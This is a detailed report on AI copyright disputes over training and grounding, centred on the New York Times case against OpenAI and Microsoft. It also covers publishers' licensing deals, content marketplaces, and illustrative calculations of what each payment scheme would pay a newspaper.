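Stein doesn't have to follow the government's view. The government's concern about small AI companies is also weaker for grounding, because a start-up that pays per use would pay little until it had many users.

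### Why grounding could be decided differently

US courts judge each use of a work separately, so the same copy can be fair for one purpose but not another. Stein could find that OpenAI was free to train on a 1995 article but not to fetch a report published that day to answer a user's question.

OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT in 2023. ChatGPT first gets links and short snippets from Bing, then requests the text of the pages that look useful. The user never sees the copied page. OpenAI argues that it copies the page only to extract facts, and that more than 96% of the alleged copies were just snippets from Bing.

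OpenAI's argument that it took only facts is strongest for simple facts, such as a museum's opening hours, which nobody owns however ChatGPT finds them. But a newspaper's analysis of an election also reflects how the writer chose examples, ordered points and explained them. The more of these choices an answer keeps, the weaker the argument becomes.

The publishers argue that grounding delivers the same news to the same readers as the original article. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that training was probably fair but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

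A ruling like that would help the marketplaces most. AI companies could train on old articles without paying, but they would have a legal reason to license current ones for use in answers.

Stein may not decide all the issues at once. The publishers have asked for judgment on grounding only against Microsoft, because they say the question isn't ready to be decided against OpenAI until the court resolves a separate dispute over sanctions. OpenAI has asked Stein to approve its browsing feature anyway.

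OpenAI also argues that publishers gave permission by not refusing it. In March 2023 the company announced its browsing agent, ChatGPT-User, and explained how to block it in robots.txt. Employees of the Times discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the newspaper waited nearly a year before blocking the agent. OpenAI says it had an implied licence for the copies made before then. The publishers answer that copyright isn't an opt-out system, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

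If Stein accepts OpenAI's argument, a publisher that leaves its robots.txt file open while it waits for buyers could be giving its articles away. The argument would be weaker for visits since December 2025, when OpenAI began warning that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. A publisher's failure to block visits is weak evidence of consent if OpenAI might have ignored the block anyway.

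### Is an unpaid licence fee a loss?

The publishers say the harm to their market includes lost licence fees as well as lost readers. The growth of marketplaces could influence this part of the case. The publishers point out that other AI companies already pay for news. The Times, for example, licenses its work to Amazon for training as well as answers. The publishers argue that if there is a market for articles, OpenAI damages it by taking them without paying.

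The objection is that this argument is circular. The judge can't assume that OpenAI owed a fee without also assuming that it needed permission, which is the question he has to decide.

A critic may normally quote a few lines from a novel without paying. Suppose novelists opened a marketplace that sold permission to quote at $5 a line, and a few cautious newspapers used it. The novelists could then argue that every review that quoted them without paying cost them money. If courts accepted that argument, copyright owners could eliminate fair use of their work by offering to sell licenses.

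A rule that lost fees never count would also cause trouble. Selling film rights is an established part of a novelist's business, but under that rule a film studio could adapt a novel without paying and argue that the author had lost nothing, because the studio owed a fee only if it needed permission. Courts therefore have to decide which markets belong to the copyright owner.

The Second Circuit considered this question in 1994, in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a collective, the Copyright Clearance Center. The court counted the lost licence fees, but limited the circularity by considering only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. It reasoned that unpaid copying is less fair when the user has a ready way to pay.

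In 2006 the same court reached a different result over a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced the band's concert posters at reduced size. The court found the use transformative and held that the posters' owner therefore couldn't claim lost licence fees. The publisher had paid other owners for pictures, but the court said its willingness to pay did not mean it had to.

These two decisions bind Stein, and they make the fourth factor depend heavily on the first. If he finds training as transformative as OpenAI says, the existence of licences won't help the publishers much. But if he finds that grounding only repackages the news, a working marketplace could count strongly against companies that don't pay.

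A more recent Second Circuit case involved a service that resembles grounding. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search for and watch clips. In 2018 the court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative but ruled against TVEyes because it was depriving Fox News of licence fees. The court inferred from the clients' payments to TVEyes that such fees were available. However, TVEyes showed Fox's actual footage, whereas ChatGPT normally presents information in new words.

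### What the AI rulings have said

Judges in AI cases have disagreed about licence fees, and so has the U.S. Copyright Office.

| Decision or report | Conclusion on fair use | Do lost licence fees count? |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Delaware trial court, February 2025 | Not fair | Yes, even for a potential market in training data |
| U.S. Copyright Office report, May 2025 | Depends on the facts | Yes, where licences are available or likely to become so |
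| Bartz v. Anthropic, California trial court, June 2025 | Training was fair; building a library of pirated books was not | No, authors aren't entitled to a market in training licences |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California trial court, June 2025 | Fair, on the evidence the authors offered | No, that would be circular for a transformative use |

The Ross ruling went furthest. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The judge said it didn't matter whether Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had trained its own tools on them, because the effect on a potential market for training data was "enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). The circularity objection is strongest here, because a market that doesn't exist yet is weak evidence of a loss.

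The Copyright Office, whose conclusions don't bind courts, took a more cautious view, which would give marketplaces a larger role. It concluded that unlicensed training is less likely to be fair use where AI companies can obtain licences, but that the fourth factor may favour the companies where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. A marketplace that could cheaply license content from thousands of small newspapers would remove some of those obstacles. The office also considered grounding less likely to be transformative when the system summarises news articles.

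The two California judges rejected the claim for licence fees but disagreed about another kind of harm. In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI could flood the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. He thought this "market dilution" would often defeat fair use if authors proved it, but Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely tried to prove it. The theory avoids the circularity problem because the harm is lost sales rather than an unpaid licence fee.

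The news publishers' case rests partly on the argument that AI-generated articles could compete with theirs on a large scale. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices, less than a cent each. The Justice Department replies that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition by works that don't resemble theirs. It points out that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and nobody thinks she owed him a share of her later sales. But Chhabria's concern was with scale, and Didion couldn't produce a million articles. The publishers still have to show that generated articles take readers or advertising from theirs.

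Anthropic later settled the Bartz case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The amount is a poor guide to the price of a training licence, because the judge had already ruled that the training was fair use and Anthropic paid to end claims over pirated copies.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, upheld the decision against Ross. It was the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a unanimous panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross had used the material for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Neither reason depends on a market for training licences.

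The decision helps publishers, but less than a victory over a chatbot would. Ross's tool didn't generate text, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than ChatGPT competes with a newspaper, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) explained before the ruling. The decision also doesn't bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the reasoning should worry companies such as OpenAI (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues instead that the court did fair use a disservice.

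Evidence of lost business seems to have mattered in the Third Circuit. In April 2026 it found that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, was probably making fair use of technical standards even though it copied them word for word. The result depended on the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking its market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The publishers insist that OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove there was no harm, because fair use is a defence. If Judge Stein agrees, gaps in the evidence on web traffic will hurt the defendants more than the publishers.

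### The local newspapers' lawsuit

In June 2026, more than 30 local newspaper companies, which own a combined 400 titles, also sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of scraping articles for ChatGPT and Copilot without permission, according to *News generative AI deals revealed* (Tobitt, 2026). Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI are still playing the fair use card*, covered the lawsuit under a headline quoting the phrase "death knell for local journalism".

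These newspapers are in a different position from the Times. If a newspaper sends the only reporter to a council meeting, Copilot can't get the story anywhere else, so the article is unusually valuable to it. But readers mostly want the facts, such as what the council decided and who voted against it, and Copilot can repeat those in its own words without infringing copyright. The newspaper's best argument is probably that Copilot had to copy the whole article to find them.

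Local publishers may also find it harder to show that they lost licence fees, since AI companies rarely offered them licences. If Microsoft opens its marketplace to every local newspaper under a standard contract, small publishers will have better evidence that AI companies could have paid them, at least for later copying.

Copyright registration could matter as much as fair use. A publisher that didn't register its articles in time can't claim the $750 minimum and has to prove what it lost or what the infringer gained. A local newspaper whose articles might earn $5,000 a year from an AI company could recover less than it would spend on suing, which is one reason to sue as a group.

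### Microsoft as defendant and market operator

Microsoft's marketplace is not an admission that the company needed permission for its earlier copying. The Second Circuit said in the Grateful Dead case that a company may pay for some material and still rely on fair use for the rest. That rule is sensible, because if every licence counted as an admission, AI companies facing lawsuits would be safer refusing to pay anyone.

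The marketplace also sells more than permission, so when Microsoft pays for an article to use in Copilot, the payment doesn't show how much of the price is for copyright. The publishers would have stronger evidence if Microsoft paid for open web pages that Bing had already indexed, because it would mostly be buying permission.

The marketplace undermines any claim that paying for grounding is impractical, because Microsoft has shown that it can deliver licensed articles to Copilot, record their use and pay for them. Microsoft has also said that premium content improves Copilot's answers, which makes it harder to argue that the articles add little. But its main arguments in court are that publishers could opt out of grounding and can't show that it replaced their work, and neither argument depends on licensing being difficult.

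The marketplace is weaker evidence about training, because Microsoft announced it for grounding, years after most of the copying at issue in the lawsuit began. The publishers can point to older licences that cover training, including OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press and News Corp.

The marketplace would be useful to Microsoft whichever way the case ends, so it isn't evidence of the outcome Microsoft expects either. If Stein rules that grounding needs permission, Microsoft will already have a system through which other AI companies can buy it. If he rules that grounding is fair use, Copilot can use open web pages for free, and Microsoft can keep the marketplace for paywalled articles.

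Microsoft's lawyers are asking for a ruling that would reduce what Microsoft has to pay publishers in the marketplace for Copilot's use of their content. The marketplace has not stopped some publishers from suing. USA Today Co., which helped design it, has sued OpenAI. The pilot contracts are confidential, so it is unclear whether Microsoft asked publishers to give up claims over past copying in return for joining.

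## Whether publishers have moved from lawsuits and one-off deals to marketplaces

According to a common account, publishers sued AI companies or signed one-off deals with them from 2023 to 2025, then began selling through marketplaces instead in 2026. In April, *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), an article by the British law firm Lewis Silkin, called licensing the "pragmatic alternative" while courts and Parliament left the law unsettled. By October, Pachal thought a real market for articles used in AI answers was forming.

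The public record so far does not show that publishers are suing less or that they increasingly license through marketplaces. They filed about as many lawsuits in 2026 as in 2025, and most of the deals they announced were still with individual AI companies.

### Two lists and their gaps

Press Gazette keeps a running list of lawsuits and deals between publishers and AI companies around the world, which Tobitt compiles from announcements, legal claims and other outlets' reports. It concentrates on news publishers but includes a few others, such as Getty Images and Reddit. It can't include deals that both sides keep secret. Its entries also vary widely in size: one is a legal letter from the parenting forum Mumsnet to OpenAI, and another covers the more than 500 publications that signed with ProRata.

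Rob Kelly, who once ran content licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, keeps a log of AI content licensing deals but not lawsuits. He started it in May 2024 after reading about News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, and he uses press releases, company filings, earnings calls and analysts' estimates, according to Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that he had logged 99 deals by late September 2026. Of the 91 he had logged by June, 48 involved news publishers, and most of the others covered music, pictures and other material (Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals*, 2026).

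Kelly's log also leaves out private deals. JC Cangilla, who used to make content deals for Meta, told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private deals alongside the 91 public ones. This is one person's guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the log leaves out most deals.

### The counts

Press Gazette's list has 23 lawsuits up to the end of May 2026. At least eight more followed by late November. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker that a public-relations trade site compiles from press reports, lists six of them:

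- More than 30 local newspaper companies sued OpenAI and Microsoft.
- The Seattle Times and Newsday also sued OpenAI and Microsoft.
- USA Today Co. sued OpenAI.
- Four Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic.
- News Corp sued Brave, a browser company that it accuses of scraping articles and selling them to AI companies.
- The New York Times and three other newspapers also sued Brave.

The how-to website Wikihow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil also sued OpenAI, according to *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

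| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 2 | 6 | 12 | 11 by late November |
| Deals, Press Gazette | 3 | 20 | 17 | 3 by the end of May |
| Deals, Everything-PR | 2 | 12 | 15 | 15 by 26 November |
| Deals, Kelly (all media) | 12 | 28 | about 32 | about 27 by late September |

The Press Gazette row leaves out five entries for grants, training programmes, a sponsorship and a paid trial of an AI tool. The Everything-PR row leaves out one entry that combines several Shutterstock deals from 2023 and 2024.

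Kelly's last two figures are estimates. In Media & the Machine's *AI Content Deals Hit New High* (December 2025), he counted 10 deals before Cloudflare introduced its blocking features that July and 22 since. If all of these date from 2025, that year had about 32 deals, which leaves 19 of his 91 for the first half of 2026. Eight more by late September bring the 2026 count to 27, a rate of about 36 a year. He projected the same rate in June, although the same article mentions a "dip in 2025" that these numbers don't show.

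The apparent drop to three deals in early 2026 may partly reflect gaps in Press Gazette's list, which by the end of May did not yet include the agreements that the Brazilian newspaper Folha signed with Google and OpenAI that spring. The other two rows show no drop.

The number of lawsuits understates how many publishers went to court in 2026. The companies that brought the local newspapers' case own 400 titles, but the case counts once, just as Mumsnet's letter does. *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* (Bryant, 2026) reported the suit in late June, almost five months after Microsoft announced its marketplace.

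Marketplace agreements are harder to count, because Kelly treats them as ordinary licensing deals. Press Gazette and Everything-PR each list only one, which People Inc. signed with Microsoft in November 2025. Kelly named three publishers that December: People Inc., Condé Nast and Gannett (now USA Today Co.). Microsoft named seven in February 2026. Even seven is less than half the number of deals Everything-PR lists for 2026 alone.

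Of those 15 deals, 12 are between one publisher and one AI company. Google's News AI pilot involves many publishers but only one buyer. The other two work more like marketplaces. Members of the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, can supply articles to the AI company Bria, which builds tools for businesses and splits the revenue equally with publishers. Seventeen publishers, including the Associated Press, People Inc. and the USA Today Network, license articles for AI agents that companies build with Snowflake's Cortex tools.

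### Less training, more access

The logs show a change in what publishers sell. In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included training. By September 2026, Kelly put the share that emphasised training at roughly 40% to 50%, The Media Copilot reports. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Kelly's count of deals for live access and attribution is better evidence. These deals give an AI company current content as publishers produce it, or let it show the content with credit and links. Kelly logged 2 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Their share of the deals in the table rose from 17% to 39% and then to about 56%. John Monterubio, a lawyer quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *What the Washington Post's deal with OpenAI says about the future* (2025), had noticed the same trend by May 2025. He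 thought AI companies would still pay for training, but that deals would increasingly focus on sending readers to publishers' websites.

The two California court rulings of June 2025 may have contributed, since they gave AI companies less reason to pay to train on publishers' content. But live-access deals were already growing in 2024, when AI companies were adding search to their chatbots and needed current articles.

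Some of the largest deals still cover training. News Corp's agreement with Meta, signed in March 2026 and worth up to $50 million a year, covers training as well as answers, according to Everything-PR. Kelly also argues that AI companies haven't run out of training material, because people keep recording more of the world.

Many publishers now sell the right to display their content (as summaries, quotes, logos and links in an AI product) rather than the right to train on it. For example, Media & the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* notes that The Guardian's announcement of its OpenAI deal doesn't mention training.

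Some companies would rather gain customers from AI answers than collect a licensing fee. Under Yelp's deal with OpenAI, ChatGPT includes a button that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote. Kelly calls this "licensing content to commerce". He expects the New York Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers, though neither side has announced a settlement. One $100 subscription sold this way would bring in as much as 10,000 uses of a newspaper's content at a hypothetical $10 per thousand.

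Live access suits a marketplace, but two companies can also arrange it directly. In March 2026, the British publisher Reach licensed its articles directly to Amazon for the Alexa assistant and the Nova AI model. Reach's chief executive, Piers North, told staff that Amazon would pay according to use rather than a flat fee, and that the deal had potential as a "repeatable model". Tobitt reported that Reach was also considering legal action against OpenAI at the time.

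### USA Today Co. sells and sues

USA Today Co. helped Microsoft design its marketplace and was one of the launch partners, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 8 October 2026, it sued OpenAI in federal court in New York over reporting from 19 publications, including Louisville's Courier Journal, according to *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (Goodman and Sonka, 2026). The company is seeking $250 million, but the case is on hold until the court rules in other cases against OpenAI.

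The lawsuit and the marketplace concern different uses of articles. The company accuses OpenAI of using its articles to train ChatGPT, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*, whereas Microsoft's marketplace sells articles for future answers. Marketplace sales don't compensate publishers for past training, so even a publisher that earned well from them would have a reason to sue. US copyright claims also generally expire after three years, so publishers that learned about the training in 2023 may have sued partly because a deadline was approaching.

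USA Today Co. sued only OpenAI, while the Seattle Times, Newsday and the local newspapers sued Microsoft too. USA Today Co. already had deals with Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity, so it may have sued OpenAI because OpenAI doesn't pay it. Its contract with Microsoft could also rule out a lawsuit, but the terms are confidential.

Other large publishers also combine licences and lawsuits. News Corp licenses content to OpenAI, Meta and Apple, and is suing Perplexity and Brave. CNN licenses content to Meta and Google, and is suing Perplexity. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI companies to pay for its journalism, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". A lawsuit can also lead to a sale. Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled in May 2026 by signing a commercial agreement with it.

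### Microsoft's separate deal with Nine

On 3 July 2026, Microsoft and Nine Entertainment announced an agreement covering The Australian Financial Review, The Sydney Morning Herald, The Age and other titles. Copilot can ground its answers in the full text of Nine's articles, including paywalled text. It shows users headlines, snippets and summaries, with links to the full stories, according to Microsoft (2026). AdNews reports that the companies did not disclose the price.

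Microsoft's deal with Nine is probably bilateral, although nobody has said so explicitly. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the marketplace, and neither do AdNews or *Nine, Microsoft sign Australian-first AI news content deal* (Lee, 2026). The announcement names only Copilot, whereas a marketplace would offer Nine's articles to other buyers too. If Nine had joined the marketplace, Microsoft would have had good reason to mention it, because a well-known Australian publisher would have helped promote the marketplace.

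Microsoft's deal with Nine could still be part of the marketplace, perhaps through the bring-your-own-license feature, even though the marketplace isn't mentioned. Negotiating the deal individually doesn't rule this out, because Microsoft also negotiated the pilot publishers' contracts one by one.

Nine sells its journalism directly to other companies. By February 2026 it had licensed articles to two Australian companies for their own AI systems. *Nine launches authenticated AI pilot for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in late November Nine began testing a service that lets business subscribers connect its journalism to their internal AI tools. The service uses the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking AI tools to outside sources. Each subscriber has to log in, so Nine can control access without a marketplace.

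### Replacement, small publishers or an extra route

Marketplaces do not seem to have replaced separate deals, even for publishers that have joined one. Microsoft's Nikhil Kolar complained to Digiday that the older way of licensing was not scalable, but People Inc. and USA Today Co. both signed with Meta in December 2025, a month after they announced that they were joining Microsoft's marketplace. The Associated Press reportedly signed with Anthropic in November 2026. News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones has told AI companies to negotiate with it directly, and in May 2026 it changed its robots.txt files to refuse all bots except those it has approved.

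Marketplaces might instead serve publishers too small to get a deal of their own. That would explain why Microsoft wants a standard contract, and it fits OpenAI's practice of signing one publisher per country, which Madhav Chinnappa described in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. OpenAI has since departed from that practice, signing two newspaper groups in India in September 2026 and two more media groups in France in November, after its earlier deal with Le Monde. It also signed Village Media, a Canadian publisher, which receives funding, technical support and credits for OpenAI's services.

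Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are in the hardest position, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them. Mid-sized publishers could therefore gain the most from a standard contract. But so far, the publishers named in Microsoft's pilot are large, and many small publishers have sued. ProRata signed hundreds of publications on shared terms, but as far as Kelly knows, it hasn't paid them yet.

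The counts suggest that large publishers use marketplaces in addition to lawsuits and one-off deals. All seven publishers Microsoft named, or their parent companies, have also signed bilateral deals with AI companies. At least three are suing an AI company: USA Today Co. is suing OpenAI, and Condé Nast and Vox Media are suing Cohere. A publisher can sell current articles through Microsoft, negotiate a larger licence with Meta and sue OpenAI over training, because each involves a different company or a different use of its work.

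The record is weaker evidence against the idea that marketplaces serve small publishers. If 1,000 local newspapers accepted a standard contract online, few would issue a press release, so Press Gazette and Kelly might both miss the deals. Microsoft would have good reason to announce such a number, but it has not published one.

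## What each scheme would pay the same publisher

A publisher that can sell through several routes has to decide which are worth using. The payments are hard to compare because each scheme bases them on a different measure and most prices are secret.

| Scheme | What counts | Who sets the price | Who measures use | Can the publisher check the count? | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
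| Flat fee in a bilateral deal | Nothing; the fee buys access | Publisher and AI company, by negotiation | Nobody needs to | There is no count | The whole fee; a trained model keeps what it learned |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Uses in grounded answers; exact unit undisclosed | Publisher and Microsoft in the pilot; undecided after that | Microsoft | Only through Microsoft's reports | Income from Copilot and Yahoo |
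| Amazon's reported marketplace | | | | | |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Pages fetched | Publisher | Cloudflare | Yes, in its own server logs | Income from crawlers that pay |
| Internet Licensing Collective | Uses, weighted by type | Collective and buyer | Apparently the buyer | Undisclosed | Its share of the pool; other contracts continue |
| Google's pilot | "Significant" contributions to answers | Google | Google | No | The payments; Google's AI can still use the articles |

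Amazon's row is blank because no terms are public. According to Rijo, AWS has a separate service for charging crawlers per request, which settles payments in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency).

A publisher loses little by leaving most of these schemes, mainly because they pay little so far. Leaving also achieves little if the AI company keeps using the articles, as Google can. A publisher that leaves Pay Per Crawl can at least block the crawlers it used to charge.

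### One newspaper, one month

Suppose a newspaper could choose any of these schemes. Every input in the next table is invented.

| Scheme | Invented inputs for one month | Newspaper receives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $60,000 a year | $5,000 |
| Payment per use, as in Microsoft's marketplace | 1,000,000 grounded answers at $5 per thousand, of which the newspaper keeps 70% | $3,500 |
| Share of a pool, as in the collective | 0.4% of all weighted uses, in a pool of $500,000 | $2,000 |
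| Price per crawl, as with Cloudflare | 200,000 crawls, of which 10% pay $0.005 each | $100 |
| Google's pilot | No formula available | Impossible to compute |

The ranking of the schemes depends on the inputs and could easily change. The flat fee pays the newspaper more than payment per use only if its articles contribute to fewer than about 1.43 million answers a month. Under the flat fee, the AI company bears the risk that few people will ask about the newspaper's subjects, while the newspaper earns nothing more for answers beyond that number.

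The newspaper may also lose readers to the answers. If it loses 100,000 visits that would each have earned 2 cents (also invented figures), its revenue falls by $2,000. The flat fee would then leave it $3,000 ahead and payment per use $1,500 ahead. The pool would exactly cover the loss, and the crawl fees would leave it $1,900 short.

The price per thousand answers that covers the loss is:

> **$2,000 ÷ (1,000 thousand answers × 0.70) = $2.86**

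This price stays the same however many answers there are, as long as the newspaper loses one visit for every ten answers. At that rate, it loses 100 visits, worth $2, per thousand answers, and buyers must pay $2.86 for its 70% share to cover the loss.

The newspaper should treat $2.86 as its lowest acceptable price only if its paywall keeps AI companies out, because then joining is what causes it to lose visits. If AI companies can already read its articles for free, it will lose the visits whether it joins or not, so even $100 is better than nothing.

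The calculation here assumes that the newspaper loses one visit for every ten answers. Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*, reports that the 94% figure comes from Microsoft's own data. If ten in every hundred searches used to bring the newspaper a visit, it would lose 9.4 visits per hundred answers after a 94% cut, which is close to the assumed rate. If only two in a hundred did, it would lose 1.9 visits and the break-even price would fall to about 54 cents. The 94% is also a maximum, so many publishers will have lost a smaller share of their clicks.

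### Price matters more than the counting rule

Doubling any input doubles the payment calculated from it, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. For payment per use, these are the price and the rule for what counts as a use.

If the price were $1 per thousand, as it might be for match reports, the newspaper would receive $700 instead of $3,500. If it were $40, as it might be for product tests, the newspaper would receive $28,000. If the price stayed at $5 but the million uses were retrievals, and the contract counted only pages that end up in answers, the newspaper would receive $525 at the 15% rate that AirOps found for ChatGPT. The counting rule changes the payment by a factor of nearly seven, based on a measured rate. The price changes it by a factor of 40, but the price range is a guess.

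The operator's share matters less, at least in this example. If the newspaper kept 90% instead of 70%, it would receive $4,500. But a publisher may have to accept whatever share becomes customary. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that the prices and intermediaries' cuts companies are settling on now will be hard to change later, and calls for policymakers to step in before then.

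### Replacing invented prices with published ones

Cloudflare's scheme has a published minimum price of $0.001 a page, according to the Prebid guide that Rijo describes. At that price the newspaper's 20,000 paid crawls would earn $20 rather than $100, before Cloudflare takes a share that it doesn't publish. Even if all 200,000 crawls were paid, they would earn only $200. Cloudflare hasn't named the crawlers that pay through it, so the assumption that 10% of crawls are paid is a guess.

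The minimum happens to equal what the data broker Exa charges for scraped copies, $1 for 1,000 pages. A newspaper that charges half a cent per page therefore asks five times as much as Exa for the same text.

SimpleFeed's listing for ADWEEK on AWS sets a much higher price, 12 cents for the first delivery of each article to a buyer. If the newspaper published 2,000 articles a month and ten buyers took all of them at that price, they would pay $2,400 a month. The newspaper would need to keep at least 83% of that to cover the lost visits, but SimpleFeed hasn't published the publisher's share. Few buyers would want every article in a general newspaper.

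The flat fee can only be checked against other deals. OpenAI's estimated fixed fee to People Inc. was about 1% of the publisher's revenue. At that ratio, a newspaper would need $6 million in annual revenue to get $60,000. It would also need an AI company willing to negotiate, and Pachal wrote in October 2026 that the big agreements seemed to be slowing down. The number of announced deals hadn't fallen by then, but a small deal counts the same in that total as one worth $50 million a year.

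The invented pool of $500,000 a month is probably too large. To distribute that much after running costs of 10%, the collective would have to collect about $6.7 million a year. A single buyer paying 10% of its revenue would need to earn $67 million a year from its AI product to cover that. The newspaper's share is also high. Schwartz puts the membership at more than 3,000, so an equal split would give each member at most $167 a month, and the example gives the newspaper 12 times as much.

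Some payments from Google's pilot have been reported, but no price has. Several small sites received less than $1,000 over several months, which is less than $250 a month if "several" means four. The best-paid known participant earns more than $83,000 a month. A newspaper can't tell where in that range it would fall until it joins, and the earnings it then sees are only an estimate. Rijo notes that tax can reduce the amount Google transfers and that local payment thresholds can also affect it.

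Microsoft has published no price, so this comparison has to use the $5 figure. Nikhil Kolar told Digiday that buyers are comfortable paying different amounts, and that each will do its own calculation based on the revenue it generates. A free chatbot and an investment bank could therefore offer very different prices for the same article.

If the newspaper received all of the first four payments, each from a different buyer, it would get $10,600 a month, or about 2% of its annual revenue of $6 million. That would fit the argument in The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) that AI companies can't sustainably be the main buyers of content. Licensing made up a larger share at People Inc., 18% of digital revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes money from Apple News and other partners that aren't AI companies.

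### When substitutes push the price towards zero

The example assumes that a buyer would agree to a price of $5. According to Pachal, Brian Morrissey argues that prices for most content will fall close to zero because so much of it is interchangeable.

Suppose two websites have equally good enchilada recipes and an AI company needs only one. The first asks for 1 cent per use. The second has already paid to develop its recipe, so it gains from any price above the cost of sending the page, and it asks for only half a cent. The first can then go lower. The price ends up near that cost, a tiny fraction of a cent, regardless of what either site spent on testing recipes. If a blogger gives away a recipe that is just as good, the price is zero.

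The argument is strongest for sports scores, which are bare facts that hundreds of sites publish within seconds. It also works for most recipes, but less well. A recipe that a test kitchen has cooked 20 times is more reliable than an untested one, and someone who asks for a particular cook's version won't accept another. A buyer might pay a little for that reliability or for a particular cook's version, depending on how much users care about the difference.

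The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that a single work adds approximately nothing to a training collection of a trillion tokens, so licensing works one by one doesn't scale. But he sees a plausible case for licensing articles that an AI agent retrieves and quotes or closely paraphrases. An individual article matters more in retrieval because the agent selects only a few pages for each question. If it retrieves eight, only one may contain the answer.

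A publisher can charge a high price for exclusive reporting only until other sites rewrite it, which happens within hours for a national scandal. Other sites have little reason to rewrite a story about a town council's budget, so the local newspaper can charge a high price for it for years, but to very few customers.

Specialist archives are better protected from substitutes. A competitor can't quickly reproduce a trade journal's 40 years of reporting on corrosion in bridges, and an engineering firm might pay well for an answer that affects a repair costing millions. The archive would be much less useful in a free chatbot. The journal still needs a working paywall, because an unlicensed copy of an article is the closest substitute for a licensed one.

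Pachal replies that Morrissey's argument looks right only if one considers publishers' own deals and ignores the data brokers' market, estimated at $1 billion. But a market can be large even when each article earns almost nothing. A broker charging a tenth of a cent per page, for example, could still earn a great deal from volume.

The newspaper in the example would probably sell both kinds of content. Suppose 900,000 of its million answers use news that other sites also carry, at 10 cents per thousand, and 100,000 rely on its own investigations, at $40 per thousand. Buyers would pay $90 for the first group and $4,000 for the second, and the newspaper's 70% share would be $2,863. The investigations would bring in 98% of that, but the total would be less than at a uniform $5 per thousand, so pricing by value doesn't necessarily favour a publisher with some exclusive work.

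### Dividing credit among sources that agree

Even when a buyer will pay for an answer, someone has to divide the money among the sources. This is hardest when several sources contain the same information.

Google could test each source by comparing the answer with and without it, but this test gives no credit to sources that duplicate each other. Suppose an answer draws on three articles. A and B carry the same election results, and C explains why turnout fell. On a scale from 0 to 10, an answer with only the results scores 6, and the explanation adds 4. Removing C lowers the score by 4, but removing only A or only B leaves it at 10.

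Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, propose a rule from game theory instead. The Shapley value imagines the sources arriving one at a time:

> **A source's value = the average improvement when it arrives, over every possible order of arrival**

A arrives before B in half of the orders and adds 6 points. In the other half it arrives after B and adds nothing, so its value is 3. B's value is also 3. C adds 4 points in every order.

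| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one source at a time | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal split | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The values convert directly into payments. If the answer earned 2 cents and the AI company shared half, A and B would each receive 0.3 cents and C 0.4 cents. ProRata also shares half of its revenue with sources, but its method for dividing the money is proprietary.

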